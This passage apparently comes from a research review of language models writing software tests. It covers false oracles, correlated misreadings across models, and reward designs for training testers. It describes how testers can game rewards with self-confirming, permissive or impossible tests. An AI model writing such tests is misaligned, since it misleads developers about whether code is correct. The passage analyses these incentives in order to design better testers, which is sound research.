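The suites often failed a correct program. One reason is that a single false oracle makes the whole suite fail. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, a suite of 20 tests would pass a correct program only 36% of the time. Gaps in the specifications probably contribute too. A language model wrote the specifications from the hidden tests, under instructions to describe only the behaviour that those tests check. Where a specification left something open, the tester could choose one behaviour and the human developer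 another. If nobody checks such a failure, the coder may change code that was already correct.

This also makes the figures for wrong programs less impressive. Kimi K3's suites failed 68.5% of its wrong programs, but they passed the correct program only 35.5% of the time. They seem to have rejected programs largely regardless of whether they were correct. The comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of projects.

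By contrast, Claude Fable 5's test suites passed the human program only a little more than half of the time, yet they failed just 13% of the model's own wrong programs. We would expect this if the model misread a specification in the same way when coding and when testing. These testers never saw the code, so they could not have copied the mistake from it.

But the experiment can't establish a shared misreading. The 13% figure rests on seven projects, and the other three models don't show the same pattern. Running Fable 5's suites on another model's wrong programs, or another model's suites on Fable 5's wrong programs, would help show whether the errors were hard for any tester to find.

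Some errors might also have affected behavior that the specification didn't cover. In 38.5% of the first failures in a series of requests in BOBA's main experiment, the code passed all the tests of the new request and broke only something that had worked before. If the wrong programs in the suite experiment included errors like these, a tester that had read only the new request would have had little reason to look for them.

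### When reading the code helps

An example from BOBA shows what a tester can learn from existing code. In cleo, a Python library for command-line programs, one request was for decorators, which are markers a developer writes above a function. Used alone, the `argument` decorator registered the function as a command. The next request was for several decorators to work together on one function, and it did not specify what should happen when one is used alone. GPT-5.6 rewrote the decorators, checked the combined use and submitted its work, but a single decorator no longer registered anything.

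A tester given only the new request would probably have checked only the combined use. One that had also read the old code could have tested that a single decorator still worked. Basing that test on the program's existing behaviour would have been right here, because that behaviour was correct. But reading the code doesn't guarantee such a test, since GPT-5.6 had read it too and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve.

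*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of correct and incorrect code across eleven models. In one part of the study, each model received a task description with either a correct or an incorrect program. On the HumanEval tasks, 80.4% of tests were right when the model had seen correct code and 57.1% when it had seen incorrect code. Bug detection fell from 87.4% to 75.0% on those tasks, and from 13.5% to 7.1% on 41 examples from real projects. A description with correct code gave better results than any other prompt tested, including the description alone.

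This seems to support showing testers the code only when the code is correct. The tester read a correct program, and its tests had to find bugs in other, faulty programs. Regression testing works like this, because the current program is presumed correct and the tests guard against later mistakes. A tester checking a new program has no correct version to read. Huang and colleagues likewise say that tests based on code suit mature programs but are likely to "bake in" errors early in development.

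Their testers found 75.0% of the HumanEval bugs even after reading incorrect code, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues' testers found about 14%. Both studies count a bug as found only if the test that finds it passes on the correct program, so the counting rule doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Konstantinou and colleagues selected faults that were hard to detect.

Huang and colleagues also found that models were less likely to be misled by code they had written than by other code. This is evidence against the idea that a model is the worst possible reader of its own code. It isn't a reason to show a tester the code, though, because the comparison didn't include models that saw no code.

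The two sets of results are consistent, because an oracle copied from the code is only as correct as the code. When the expected result comes from another source, copying does little damage and the tester can benefit from reading the program, as it does in Code-A1.

Without a reference solution, it would make sense to use the code to choose test inputs but not expected results. Suppose the shop's program contained a special case for orders above 10,000 euros that the specification never mentions. Only a tester that had read the code would have a reason to try such an order. One session could read the program and propose inputs, and another that sees only the specification could state the expected results. Konstantinou and colleagues did not try this division of work, but their triggering results suggest that it could combine the strengths of both testers. Sion and April's two-phase tester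 is a partial alternative, although any tests it adds after reading the code could still copy the program's behaviour.

The session that states the expected results would still need function names and argument types to write tests that run. A project can supply these as a list of signatures, without the function bodies. Judging by BOBA, many of the resulting tests would be wrong, so when a test fails, someone should check it against the specification before anyone changes the program.

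## Does the tester need different weights?

Hiding the program from the tester prevents copying, but a coder and tester with the same weights may still misread the specification in the same way. A tester with different weights, usually a model from another provider, might avoid that misreading, but it may be worse at testing.

### What correlated misreadings cost

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues for different models in *The Specification as Quality Gate*. He writes about AI reviewers that look for bugs in AI-written code, but the argument applies equally to testers. Two models of one family share their architecture, training data and reward signal, so he treats them as two samples from the same source and expects both to miss an error almost as often as either one does alone.

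Suppose the coder and the tester each misread a requirement with probability 0.2, and that there is only one way to misread it. If they do so independently, both misread it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the two misreadings have a correlation *r*, the chance that both occur is

P(both misread) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

The coder misreads 20% of requirements either way. An independent tester reads four fifths of those correctly and so has a chance of catching the error. At a correlation of 0.5, the tester shares three fifths of the coder's misreadings and can catch only the remaining 40%. (This correlation is a different measure from Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, which would be 3 here because 12% is three times 4%.)

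If a team switches to another provider's model, though, the two models will have different weights but will still be correlated, and that correlation may be high.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Engineers faced this problem with people long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the versions decides each result. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write, without communicating, a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, and later work by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of error, mainly in geometry. The students' minds were about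 as separate as two models' weights can be, but they all worked from one specification with the same difficult passages.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429.

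One geometric mistake caused most of the problems. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Checking this requires the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the triangle is flat. Models from several providers made this mistake.

Using different providers did help somewhat. The tools mostly ran models from a single provider each, so pairs from the same tool are a rough stand-in for related weights. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 from the same tool (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 from different tools (55%). Failures were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in 12% of same-tool pairs and 32% of different-tool pairs. But none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex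 failed. A tester that understood the geometry as well as those models did would have caught the mistake whether or not it shared the coder's weights.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied twelve mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems. They scored each pair of programs by how far the two programs' shared failures exceeded chance, with 0 meaning no excess. The average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs, and pairs from different models scored only 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model. On boundary cases and other unusual inputs, the average rose to 3.39 and the gap to 0.78.

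They also combined programs by majority vote. Groups of five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from mixed models achieved 44%. But the same-model groups were more reliable, at 0.94 against 0.91, probably because the stronger models supplied more of the programs that passed the initial screening.

These studies probably overstate the danger for tests. Two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong answers, but a wrong expected result hides an error only if the coder and the tester arrive at the same wrong answer.

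*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to this by measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong. Coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement in a collection of 349 models, and with 2.2 points more in another of 71. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. If that holds for reading specifications, switching providers will help less as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models' failures resembled those of other models less, but they counted shared failures without checking whether the wrong outputs matched.

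### Same model or another provider's

None of these studies had models write tests, but Sion and April did, comparing testers that shared the coder's weights with testers that didn't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the coder, and GPT-5.5 was the tester from another provider. Sion and April used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the one for documents and payments, Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote the one for room booking, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote the one for equipment loans.

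The services had 46 seeded faults in total. Each fault was a local change to a correct program. A small visible set of tests missed the faults, and a larger hidden set caught them. In each of five runs per service, the coder wrote a program and tests for it, and then the other testers wrote tests in fresh contexts. Tests that failed on the correct reference program did not count, so a tester could not score well by rejecting everything.

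| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coder itself | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first and code later | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
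| Other provider's model, specification first and code later | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

Sion and April registered two main comparisons in advance. They compared two-phase tests written by the same model in a fresh context with the coder's own tests and with GPT-5.5's. The same model's tests did better than the coder's on 11 faults, worse on one, and tied on 34. They did better than GPT-5.5's on 13 faults and worse on none. Both differences are statistically significant.

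They later discovered that their software had called some tests without the arguments those tests needed, so 282 tests had failed on every program. Running these tests properly barely changed the results. Each set of tests had 230 chances to detect a fault (46 faults in each of five runs). The coder's tests succeeded 196 times, the same model's two-phase tests 221 times and GPT-5.5's tests 200 times.

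The experiment could not test for misreadings shared by the coder and the tester, because the coder never misread anything that mattered. All 15 of its programs passed the hidden tests. The seeded faults were changes to a correct program, so they were unrelated to how Claude Sonnet 5.5 misunderstands specifications. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a fresh context is enough or that different weights add nothing.

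The coder's tests were incomplete. In the documents service, for example, the coder correctly tied idempotency keys (labels that let a server recognise a repeated payment request) to the user but never tested this. One seeded fault tied the keys to the login session instead, and another did the same with the markers that track a user's place in a long list. The coder's tests missed these faults in all ten chances, while the same model in a fresh context caught them in six of the ten.

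The fresh tester also used extra tokens on top of the work already done, and it could add tests after seeing up to six altered programs that its earlier tests had missed. Sion and April did not give the coder the same extra tokens and feedback for its own tests. Doing so might have closed part of the gap. Reading the code was also safer here than in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, because the code was correct.

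Effort explains less of the difference between the providers. The same-model tester that worked from the specification alone used slightly fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 but detected more faults, 90.6% against 85.1%. With only two models, however, provider and ability are confounded. Claude Sonnet 5.5 may be better at testing these services, whoever wrote the program. To separate the two explanations, GPT-5.5 would have to write programs too, and both models would have to test them.

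Two smaller results support different answers. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the documents specification. In most runs, the same-model tester that started from the specification asked about two of them, including whether an empty idempotency key is valid. Neither the coder nor GPT-5.5 ever asked about those two. A model can therefore notice in a fresh session what it missed while coding. However, with the faulty software corrected, the same model's two-phase tests wrongly rejected the coder's correct program in 8 of 15 runs, while GPT-5.5's tests never did.

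### Every tester against every coder

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the comparison missing from Sion and April's design, because its models wrote programs and also supplied tests for one another's programs. In each task, a new version of Python, Node.js or SQLite changes some behaviour, and a model has to repair a program so that it still meets its old requirement.

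In the main stages, the models chose repairs from a menu of code fragments. A check ran each repair on typical inputs and on extra inputs that a model had written from the release note. It released the repair if the results matched those of the old program running on the old version.

The models' inputs were often worst at catching the models' own mistakes. Inputs from gpt-oss-20b let through 14.9% of all wrong repairs on the menu, but 33.9% of the wrong repairs that gpt-oss-20b itself had chosen. For qwen3.6-35b-a3b, the figures were 10.0% and 32.6%. Inputs from a separate session of GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, let through only 8.3% and 5.4% of the wrong repairs chosen by these two models, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that misunderstands a release note is likely to write tests with the same misunderstanding.

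That seems to favour a tester with different weights, but GPT-5.6-luna was also the strongest model and wrote valid inputs for more tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore took the 21 tasks for which every model had written at least one valid input and applied each model's inputs to each model's wrong repairs. The table shows the share of wrong repairs that the check released, so lower is better.

| Writer of the inputs | Repairs by GPT-5.6-luna | Repairs by Qwen3-8B | Repairs by gpt-oss-20b | Repairs by qwen3.6 |
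|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | **0.000** | 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.400 | **0.143** | 0.179 | 0.106 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.200 | 0.257 | **0.268** | 0.021 |
| qwen3.6 | 0.400 | 0.157 | 0.214 | **0.234** |

The bold figures, where one model did both jobs, average 0.161, while the others average 0.187. Each model has the same share in both averages, so differences in general ability should largely cancel out. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that the writer's ability matters more than its independence from the model that made the repair.

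The average combines opposite results, however. GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen3-8B were the best of the four at catching their own wrong repairs, while gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6 were the worst at catching theirs. If we leave GPT-5.6-luna out of both roles, the average result reverses, and the other three models let through 21.5% of their own wrong repairs and 15.6% of one another's. With only 30 to 70 wrong repairs per model, neither result is strong evidence.

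This comparison also leaves out the most direct effect of a shared misreading, a wrong expected result, because the models supplied only inputs. In the shop example, the tester would just need to propose an order of 50 euros, and the old program would supply the right result. A misreading could only make the tester overlook an input that would expose the error.

In a later stage, each model wrote a whole program along with one to five tests that included expected results. GPT-5.6-luna wrote the fewest wrong programs, but 15 of those 23 passed both the typical inputs and its own tests, compared with 9 of 43 for gpt-oss-20b and 10 of 65 for qwen3.6. This is partly because the weaker models' tests rejected so many programs. The tests of gpt-oss-20b rejected 65% of its correct programs, while those of GPT-5.6-luna rejected 13%. GPT-5.6-luna's programs and tests agreed most often, even when the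 programs were wrong. But each program and its tests came from a single reply, so the agreement could come from the shared context rather than the shared weights.

### A second model to fill the gaps

Different weights might also help find inputs the first tester overlooked. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for existing programs, then ran the tests on many copies of each program, each with one small seeded fault. A critic received the faults the tests had missed and wrote new tests to catch them. The critic was either Claude Sonnet 5 again or GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model with a similar price per token.

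In Otterson's original analysis, GPT-5.6-terra, the other provider's model, caught 217 faults that Claude missed, and Claude caught none that GPT-5.6-terra missed. Almost all of this difference came from an error in the experiment. The software cut off Claude's answers at 16,000 tokens and discarded the incomplete ones, but it set no such limit for GPT-5.6-terra, whose answers were shorter anyway. One program, which accounted for 185 of the 217 faults, is missing from the corrected comparison because its repeat runs kept failing. On the other four programs, the corrected difference was 5 faults to 0, which is not significant. Both critics caught all or nearly all the faults in three of those programs, which left little room for a difference.

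In a second experiment, both critics started from identical tests, five times for each of the four programs. Claude caught an average of 78% of the faults that the starting tests had missed, and GPT-5.6-terra caught 18 percentage points more (95% interval 4 to 35). More than half of the extra faults GPT-5.6-terra caught came from a single run in which one of Claude's answers was badly formatted and another reached a new limit of 32,000 tokens. Without that run, the gap falls to 13 points.

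The best hint of a shared blind spot comes from one of the programs, graph-guard. Claude's starting tests missed 10 faults in every run, and Claude as critic caught 5 of them each time. GPT-5.6-terra caught all 10 in four runs and 7 in the fifth. Claude may have the same blind spots as critic that it has as tester, or GPT-5.6-terra may be better at the numerical tolerances these faults involved. Otterson claims only a difference between two configurations of model, provider and software. Having GPT-5.6-terra write the starting tests as well would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

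The experiment doesn't cover misread specifications either. Each new test had to pass on the original program, which counted as correct, so tests with wrong expected results were discarded.

A Claude model did better than a GPT model in Sion and April's experiment, and the reverse happened in Otterson's. The models and tasks differed, but we would expect these mixed results if performance depended mainly on which model was better at the job. If different weights were a large advantage in themselves, the other provider's model should have done better in both experiments.

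### Knowledge that only some models have

Zietsman gives the clearest case of another provider's model helping. He planted one error in each of five functions that depend on specialist rules and asked four AI reviewers to check each function five times without a specification.

One function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed this in all five reviews and stated each time that the swapped values were the official rule. OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q also missed it every time, but Gemini caught it every time. If Claude had written both the function and its tests, a fresh context would probably not have helped. Switching models would have helped if the new model was Gemini, but not if it was Codex.

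All four reviewers missed an error in a medical coding rule in every review. They probably didn't know the rule, so choosing a different one of these models wouldn't have helped. Tests that Zietsman had prepared from the rules caught all five errors, but he already knew where the errors were when he prepared the tests.

Amazon Q, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed a ship-numbering error all five times, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it every time. Models from the same family therefore don't always make the same mistakes. The reviews covered five deliberately chosen errors, so they don't show how often such differences occur.

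Zietsman himself thinks that using a different model makes shared errors less likely, but that the reviewer still needs a specification to compare the code with. Adding the fuel rule to the specification would help a tester from any provider, and would usually take less effort than searching for a model that happens to have learned it.

### Weighing ability against difference

The earlier example can show how much ability a team could reasonably give up. The table uses invented numbers and the same coder, which misreads 20% of requirements. It assumes the tester always tries the revealing input, so only the tester's reading of the requirement matters.

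| Tester | Requirements it misreads | Correlation with the coder | Coder's misreadings it catches | Correct code it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | 20% | 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| Other provider, equally able | 20% | 0.2 | 64% | 16% |
| Other provider, less able | 40% | 0.2 | 40% | 35% |

An equally able tester with different weights catches many more of the coder's misreadings. It also rejects more correct code, because more of its own misreadings are of requirements the coder read correctly. The less able tester catches only as many misreadings as a tester with the coder's weights, and it rejects more than three times as much correct code. It would do better if its errors were even less correlated with the coder's, but a correlation near zero is unlikely because Ron and colleagues found joint failures across providers.

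Different weights are probably useful when the other model is about as good as the coder's, but the experiments don't show that they are necessary. I expect the largest benefit where a specification is ambiguous or relies on specialist knowledge. For routine work, it makes more sense to run the best available tester in a fresh context, even if it has the coder's weights. Where an error would be serious, a team could add a second provider's tester and have a person check the specification wherever the two testers disagree.

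An experiment with two models of similar ability could settle much of this. Each model would write programs from the same specifications, and the researchers would keep the programs that were wrong because the model misread the specification. Each model would then write tests, including the expected results, in a fresh context and without seeing any program. If each model's tests missed more of its own errors than of the other's, shared weights would be the likely cause.

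## What should the tester be rewarded for?

A fresh context or different weights can help a tester read a specification correctly, but whether it writes a demanding test depends on which tests it was rewarded for during training.

### What five tests would earn

The table shows whether each of the five tests from the shop example earns a point under each reward. The coder's program wrongly charges 5 euros on an order of exactly 50. A tied reward gives a point when the coder's program passes the test, and an opposed reward gives one when it fails. The neutral reward in the table gives a point when a correct program passes, whatever the coder's program does. The reward in the last column gives a point only if the coder's program fails and a correct program passes.

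| Test | Tied | Neutral | Opposed | Opposed, valid tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `shipping(50) == 0` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `shipping(50) == 5` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `shipping(50) >= 0` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `shipping(80) == 0` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `shipping(80) == 5` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the tied reward, the only test that reveals the fault earns nothing. The self-confirming test `shipping(50) == 5` earns a point, and so do the two weak tests, which would earn one with almost any program the coder writes.

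Under the neutral reward, the tester no longer gets credit for false oracles, but it gets as much credit for `shipping(80) == 0` as for the boundary test `shipping(50) == 0`. It is less likely to get the expected result wrong in the easier test, so this kind of neutral reward tends to steer it away from boundary cases.

The opposed reward gives the tester a point for the false oracle in `shipping(80) == 5`. An impossible test such as `shipping(80) == -1` scores even higher than the fault-revealing test, because it fails on every program, right or wrong, and earns a point each time. Rewarding a tester for every failure is as bad an incentive as having it work for the developer.

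If a correct program also has to pass the test, only a test that reveals a fault earns a point, so points become rare. No test can earn one when the coder's program is right, and when it is wrong the tester has to find the error and work out the right result. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model with 1.5 billion weights earned almost nothing for long periods under such a reward.

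Their method, TCS, therefore starts with a neutral reward. In the first stage, a test earns a point if the reference solution passes it and the test doesn't repeat an example from the task. Once about three quarters of the tests are correct, TCS switches to the reward in the last column. The 1.5-billion-weight model reached that point after 200 training steps, and a 7-billion-weight model reached it after 40.

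Xu and colleagues then had each model write 16 programs per problem and used the model's own tests to pick one. On TACO, a collection of competition problems, the larger model's tests picked a correct program 18.7% of the time before training, compared with 24.9% for a separate scoring model. After training, its tests picked correctly 35.4% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the scoring model. Both methods chose from the same programs, which had also improved with training. A version trained only to imitate a fixed set of verified fault-revealing tests did about as well as the scoring model (27.3% against 27.5%).

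### When more tests favour the wrong program

A common procedure, known as best-of-N, is to pick the program that passes the most generated tests. This can work even when many of the tests are wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues derived the condition for this and based CURE's reward on it.

Take one right program and one wrong program and run both on a randomly drawn test. Three probabilities matter:

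- *p_u* is the share of generated tests that are correct.
- *p_01* is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- *p_00* is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

If the test is correct, the right program passes, and it gains a point on the wrong program whenever the wrong one fails. This happens with probability *p_u*(1 − *p_01*). If the test is wrong, the right program fails, and the wrong program gains a point whenever it passes, with probability (1 − *p_u*)*p_00*. The right program's average lead per test is the difference:

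μ = *p_u*(1 − *p_01*) − (1 − *p_u*)*p_00*

As the number of tests grows, the right program becomes more likely to win if μ is positive, and the wrong program does if μ is negative. Suppose only 40% of the tests are correct and wrong programs pass 30% of the correct ones. The last two columns assume that the tests are independent.

| *p_00* | μ | Right program ahead after 16 tests | Right program ahead after 100 tests |
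|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16 | about 80% | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.20 | about 14% | under 1% |

In both rows, most tests are wrong and the share of correct tests is the same. Adding more tests still helps in the first row but makes things worse in the second. The effect changes from helpful to harmful at a *p_00* of about 0.47.

*p_00* usually stays low when the tester makes a careless mistake. If the tester miscalculates and expects a charge of 6 euros, hardly any program will return 6, so right and wrong programs both fail the test. Wang, Yang and colleagues say that wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs, with three exceptions: inaccurate tests, ambiguous tasks and tasks with only two possible outputs.

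The worst case is when the tester and the coder share a misreading. The tester's wrong test then expects exactly what the coder's wrong program returns, so the program passes it every time and *p_00* approaches 1.

Xu and colleagues base their guarantee on a stricter condition, that the share of tests that expose a given wrong program exceeds the share of tests that are wrong. In terms of μ, this amounts to assuming that *p_00* is 1. The first row of the table fails this condition, because 28% of the tests expose the wrong program and 60% are wrong. The condition is stricter than necessary for careless slips but about right for shared misreadings.

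CURE's formula also assumes that the tests are independent draws with the same probabilities. If the tester writes several tests in one session, each depends on the earlier ones in its context. Even tests from separate sessions can all contain the same misreading if the weights produce it every time.

An average μ can hide this. Suppose μ is 0.30 on the 70% of specifications that the tester reads correctly and −0.20 on the 30% where it shares the coder's misreading. The average is positive, at 0.15, but as the number of tests grows, the right program becomes almost certain to win on the 70% and almost certain to lose on the 30%.

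### CURE's reward and the tests it relies on

CURE uses an estimate of μ as the reward for each test. For every training problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The training procedure also runs the programs on ground-truth tests that come with the problem, and a program counts as right only if it passes all of them. The reward then follows two rules:

- If every right program passes the generated test, the test earns one point for each wrong program that fails it.
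- If any right program fails the test, it loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.

Suppose ten of the 16 shop programs are right and six contain the boundary error. The test `shipping(50) == 0` earns 6 points, and `shipping(50) == 5` loses 6. The two weak tests earn nothing because no wrong program fails them, and `shipping(80) == 5` earns nothing because no program passes it. This scoring is much better than any of the first three columns of the payoff table.

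But the scoring is only as reliable as the supplied tests. Suppose they check orders of 20 and 80 euros but not 50, and that five programs contain the boundary error while a sixth charges everyone 5 euros. The supplied tests catch only the sixth, so the other five count as right. The best test, `shipping(50) == 0`, earns nothing because it fails those five, while `shipping(80) == 0` earns a point for catching the sixth. CURE would therefore train the tester to avoid the boundary.

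As Wang, Yang and colleagues emphasise, CURE needs no ground-truth code. This makes training data easier to find, but CURE still gets its supervision from reference tests, as the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out.

The researchers trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 4,500 competition problems. Averaged across five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points, the share of programs that were correct on the first attempt by 5.3, and the share of correct picks from 16 programs by 9.0. On problems from the competition site Codeforces, the larger model's share of correct tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, and its share of correct picks from 12.5% to 25.9%.

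A model can learn to write correct tests more often without writing more demanding ones. CURE's prompt suggests that the model start with an input it can reliably handle and change the input if it is unsure of the output, which encourages easy tests. The prompt also calls for tests that distinguish right programs from wrong ones, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether they do.

A more informative comparison is with a simpler reward that gave a point to any test that all right programs passed, and so was neutral in the sense used here. After 100 training steps with the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong tests. After 100 steps with CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%. If 70% of the tests were correct in both cases, μ would be 0.42 with CURE's reward rather than 0.36, and selection would need about a quarter fewer tests to be equally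 reliable.

That is a worthwhile gain, but the correct tests written under the neutral reward still caught about 58% of wrong programs, perhaps because even an easy input exposes many errors in solutions to competition problems.

CURE's tester also helped other coders. GPT-4o-mini's picks improved by an average of 5.5 points when a 4-billion-weight model trained with CURE wrote the tests instead of GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was 1.8 points. What the tester had learned from errors in its own programs evidently helped it test other models' programs too, though it helped the stronger coder less.

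### Permissive tests and information gain

In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) call the drift towards easy tests "permissiveness collapse". Tests that every program passes are the easiest to write, so a tester rewarded for passes produces more and more of them until a pass is no evidence that a program is correct.

Their method, CoVer, rewards a test for the information its result gives about a program's quality. The quality grade *y* is the share of ground-truth tests that the program passes. The reward is the mutual information between that grade and the result *e* of the generated test, pass or fail, across the 16 programs:

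*I*(*e*; *y*) = Σ *P*(*e*, *y*) log [*P*(*e*, *y*) / (*P*(*e*)*P*(*y*))]

The reward is zero when the test's result gives no information about the grade. In one training problem, programs had to count the sequences of *N* positive integers whose product is *M*, and eight of the 16 programs were right. All eight passed a test with *N* = 3 and *M* = 12, as did one wrong program, and the test earned 0.685, the most possible for a test that nine of 16 programs pass. Every program passed a test with *N* = 1 and *M* = 1, so that test earned nothing. Both tests were correct, so a neutral reward would have scored them equally.

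Mutual information is the same whether the right programs pass a test or the wrong ones do. In the shop example, `shipping(50) == 5` separates right from wrong programs just as cleanly as `shipping(50) == 0`, but the wrong programs pass it and the right ones fail. CoVer therefore rewards a test only if better programs are more likely to pass it, meaning that the covariance between result and grade is positive.

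The grade has to give programs partial credit. Early in training, almost no program passes every ground-truth test, so an all-or-nothing grade would be the same for nearly all of them, and no test could earn a reward.

CoVer also removes duplicates. The model writes 32 tests per problem and CoVer keeps 16, favoring tests with different inputs and different patterns of passes and failures. Sixteen tests with an average correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as four independent ones, by the formula 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2). CoVer's selection raised average accuracy by 1.7 points.

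The table shows how often the 7-billion-weight model's first program was right, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Right on first attempt |
|---|---|
| CoVer | 35.9% |
| CoVer with an all-or-nothing grade | 34.8% |
| CoVer with a pass-rate reward | 33.9% |
| Coder only | 33.5% |

Training the tester with the pass-rate reward gained only 0.4 points over not training it. Two full CoVer runs differed by 0.6 points, so the gain may be chance. The result seems to be good evidence against tied rewards only if the pass-rate reward was tied, and Nunez and Najafirad define that reward in two ways. In the main text, it rewards tests that all correct programs pass, which is neutral, but in the appendix it depends on the share of all programs that pass, which is tied. It isn't clear which one they ran.

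These figures also measure the programs rather than the tests. CoVer's tests were checked more directly on new problems. Of the programs that passed three or fewer of 16 tests, 4.2% were right, compared with 86.8% of those that passed all 16. Passing the tests was therefore informative, but about one in eight programs that passed them all was still wrong.

In one such program, an instruction to copy one list to another made both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. A test can reveal this bug only if it copies a list, changes one of the two and then reads the other. All 16 generated tests were too short to do this, so the program passed them.

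CoVer has a further weakness when the coder makes the same mistake every time. If all 16 programs contain only the boundary error, they get the same grade, and no test can earn a reward. CURE does little better, because without a correct program for comparison, it gives `shipping(50) == 0` the same reward as an impossible test. Both methods therefore teach the tester least about the coder's most consistent misreadings. With a reference solution, the procedure could still distinguish the two tests.

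### Rewards for breaking programs

ATGen, the method of Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, uses a reference solution in this way. The tester sees the task and a faulty program and writes one input with its expected output. It earns a reward if the reference solution returns that output, and another if the faulty program then fails. Without a correct expected output, it can't earn the second reward, so impossible tests don't pay. (A small third reward is for following the answer format.)

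The faulty programs come from GPT-4o-mini. Once the tester catches a program, ATGen samples more programs from GPT-4o-mini until it finds one that passes the tester's test but fails the human-written ones. This program replaces the old one in the training data. ATGen doesn't train GPT-4o-mini, so the programs become harder to catch only through this selection.

| Tester | Correct expected outputs | Tests that caught the faulty program |
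|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| ATGen with a fixed set of faulty programs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGen with harder programs added | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a fixed set of faulty programs. Adding harder programs raised the score by another three points, or about 27 of the 911 programs in the evaluation. An opposed reward therefore seems to work without an opponent that adapts, at least at this level of ability.

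Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the tester for any input on which the faulty program goes wrong, even if the tester's expected output was wrong. The tester then found such an input 62.6% of the time, but only 44.7% of its expected outputs were correct. When it was rewarded only if the expected output was also correct, it found such an input 47.5% of the time, and 67.7% of its expected outputs were correct. About 30% of tests caught the fault under either reward. The tester rewarded for inputs alone had the same problem as the testers in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, which chose good inputs but gave wrong expected outputs for them.

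Searching longer for hard programs had a similar effect. When ATGen made up to 30 sampling attempts instead of 10, the tester found revealing inputs slightly more often (49.9% instead of 48.0%), but the share of correct expected outputs fell from 74.1% to 70.7%. Inputs that break good programs are often ones whose correct output is hard to work out.

Training can avoid this problem if the tester doesn't have to give the correct expected output. In *ACE* (2026), the tester proposes only inputs, and in Code-A1, Wang, Yan and colleagues replace a wrong expected output with the reference solution's. Both methods remove the incentive to choose easy inputs just to get the output right. But a tester trained this way may not learn to work out the correct output, which it will need to do when there is no reference solution.

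In ATGen, only the tester learns. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, which trains two separate models, a tester and a coder, against each other. The tester writes a whole test suite from the task description, without seeing a program. Any test that the reference solution fails is discarded, and the first part of the tester's reward is the fraction of the coder's programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. If those tests catch four of six programs, this part is 0.67.

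The second part rewards correct tests:

validity = number of correct tests / max(number of tests, τ)

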